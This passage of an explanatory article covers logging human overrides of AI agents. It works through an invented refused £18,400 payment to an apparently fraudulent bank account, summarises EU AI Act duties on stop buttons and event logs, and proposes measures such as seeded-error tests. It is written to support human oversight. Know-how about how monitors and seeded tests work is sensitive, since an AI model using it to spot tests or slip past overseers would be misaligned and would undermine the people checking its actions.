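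Banks, by contrast, track overrides by analyst. This makes sense because some people override well and others badly, as the study of bail judges showed. An organisation that ignores these differences can't give extra training to an overseer who misses most errors or more freedom to one who is usually right. But a bank can judge its analysts by whether their loans went bad, and an override log alone doesn't give a manager that kind of evidence about overseers.

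One compromise is to use the written reasons only to improve the agent and the instructions, and to assess reviewers separately, using deliberately planted errors and an independent check of both their approvals and their refusals. The organisation should tell reviewers that it can't guarantee the reasons will never be used for anything else, because an investigator or a court may demand the log after a serious accident.

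### One refused payment, recorded twice

Overseers shouldn't have to copy out details that the tool can record automatically, such as the exact action, the agent's stated grounds, what was on the screen, the agent's version and the time. A contributor to *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission website, points out that some of what an overseer faces exists only at the moment of the decision, so nobody can reconstruct it later unless the system recorded it then.

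Automatic capture may fill the log with customers' personal details and make staff feel watched, so the organisation has to limit who can see the records and how long it keeps them. A record of what was on the screen also doesn't prove that the overseer read it.

In this invented example, an agent that pays invoices asks to send £18,400 to a printing company. The company's bank details have apparently changed, and the overseer refuses. The weak entry comes from a form with a compulsory box, and the strong entry comes from a log that follows the choices above.

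| Field | Weak entry | Strong entry | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Payment | Pay £18,400 to Harlow Print for invoice 2291, to the account ending 4471 | System |
| Agent's grounds | (not recorded) | Invoice matches the order; new bank details came by email on 3 March | System |
| Evidence on screen | (not recorded) | Invoice, order and email, but not the supplier's previous account number | System |
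| Decision | Rejected | Refused at 10:42, 50 seconds after the request; no money sent | System |
| Type of reason | Other | The agent lacked a fact | Overseer |
| Fact the agent missed | Not appropriate at this time | Harlow's accounts manager told me by phone yesterday that their bank details hadn't changed | Overseer |
| What should happen next | (no field) | Ring Harlow on the number in the contract, then pay the account they confirm | Overseer |
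| When she wrote the reason | 10:42, before she could continue | 11:15, after the refusal took effect | System |
| Reply | (no reader) | Payments engineer: the agent now holds payments to changed accounts until someone has rung the supplier | Reader |
| Later finding | (no field) | Correct override: Harlow hadn't sent the email | Reviewer |

The strong version takes the overseer perhaps half a minute longer than the weak one, because she picks one menu entry and writes two sentences. She writes only what the system couldn't know. The engineer can also see that the tool never showed her the old account number. She would have had little chance of noticing the problem without the phone call, so other overseers need that number on the screen.

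If the reason logged for an override is "Not appropriate at this time", nobody can tell whether the agent should try again the next day. If the override stopped a payment to a fraudster, an agent that tried again might make that payment.

She doesn't claim that the email is fake, because she didn't know this when she refused. The reviewer's finding goes in a separate field, which keeps hindsight out of her reason. If Harlow had changed banks that morning, the finding would have been "wrongful override", but her reason would still have been sensible. A reviewer should record both judgements.

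### What the EU AI Act requires

European law requires some of the automatic fields in this example, but only for "high-risk" AI systems, which include ones used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement.

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets overseers decide not to use them and disregard, override or reverse their output. Overseers must also be able to interrupt a system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt. The article doesn't require overseers to give a reason for any of these actions, or forbid organisations to ask for one, but making an overseer complete a form before the stop button works would fit badly with the button's purpose.

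The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12*, a law firm's copy of the provision, the logs must help to identify situations where the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and to monitor it once it is on the market and in use. An override would often be a relevant event, but this general duty doesn't mention people's reasons. Other laws may still require reasons for the final decision, such as administrative law when a public authority refuses somebody a benefit.

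These duties don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the amendment postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems (listed in the Act's Annex III) from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into products such as medical devices and machinery (Annex I), artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives a date of 2 August 2028.

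Official guidance on putting this into practice is still being developed. The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines, described in Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, cover which systems count as high-risk and what people must be told about AI. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), offers more practical advice on oversight in a guide that isn't legally binding. It recommends that the system record both the action it proposed and the one the responsible person finally carried out. This record shows what the overseer changed but not why. The guide also refers to prEN 18229-1, a European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight that was still in development in December 2025.

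### Is the log working?

The most obvious measure is the share of overrides that later prove right. A reviewer who doesn't know the overseer checks the facts for a sample of refused actions, as the reviewer did with the printing company. If the facts don't show whether an override was right, engineers can sometimes run the refused command on a copy of the data. This share can be misleading on its own, because in the earlier worked example it also rose when the effort of writing reasons only made the overseer more reluctant to override.

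Reviewers also need to find out what happened after an override. In the trial of the kidney disease alert, doctors overrode more than half of the alerts, yet they ordered what the alert recommended in 49.9% of cases, compared with 34.6% for doctors who never saw it. Many who overrode it presumably followed its advice later or by another route. Similarly, an overseer who refuses a payment the agent proposes, then makes it herself two hours later, hasn't really rejected the proposal.

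The log can't show how many wrong actions people let through, but the catch rate on seeded errors can. AESIA recommends a similar "forced error" mode, which makes deliberate mistakes to reveal whether people trust the system too much. It would allow this only in test environments, because a deliberate mistake in live use could cause a real one. But people may behave differently in a test, as Anthropic's paid testers perhaps did. An organisation that wants to measure ordinary work could have the tool intercept each seeded action, so that nothing happens even if the overseer approves it. The organisation should tell overseers about this beforehand, or they may feel tricked.

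Tests with few seeded errors give imprecise results. If overseers catch 60% of errors on average, a test with 50 seeded errors will usually give a result between 46% and 74%. A fall from 30 catches to 15 after a new form is introduced is unlikely to be chance, but a fall from 30 to 26 could easily be. The queue should also contain some safe actions that look alarming, because otherwise an overseer who refuses everything would get a perfect score.

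Software can easily count repeated wording. In Riyadh, two menu entries made up 81% of all the reasons, enough to show that the record had little value. But some repetition is legitimate, because the same reason may apply each time an agent repeats a mistake, and a language model can produce a hundred empty reasons that all differ. A better test is to give a colleague ten reasons and the ten actions they belong to, in a different order, and ask her to match them. She could match the sentence about Harlow's bank details immediately, but "not appropriate at this time" could fit any of the actions. Nobody has validated this test for override logs, but it is easy to try.

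Time per decision can reveal approvals made too fast for anyone to have considered them, such as a long script approved in two seconds. Longer isn't always better, because a well-arranged prompt can save time, as it did in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, and because an overseer may have left the prompt open while doing something else. The most useful comparison is between similar actions over time. If payment approvals used to take 40 seconds and now take five, someone should check what people are approving.

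The last measure is how many changes engineers have made to the agent because of logged reasons. Each change should link to the entries that prompted it. For example, the new rule about changed bank accounts would link to the refused payment. Engineers could inflate this number with trivial changes, so the organisation should also check whether overseers stop refusing the same thing. If overseers are still writing about changed bank details three months later, the change didn't work. If the log has led to no changes after a year, overseers are spending time on it with little benefit.

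All of these measures could improve for reasons unrelated to the log. The agent may be updated, or people may take more care because they know they are being measured, as doctors in the antibiotic trial's control practices may have done. An organisation with enough teams can account for this by giving the log to a random half of them and placing the same seeded errors in every team's queue. A few months of results would replace several of the inferences above with direct evidence about the organisation's own overseers.
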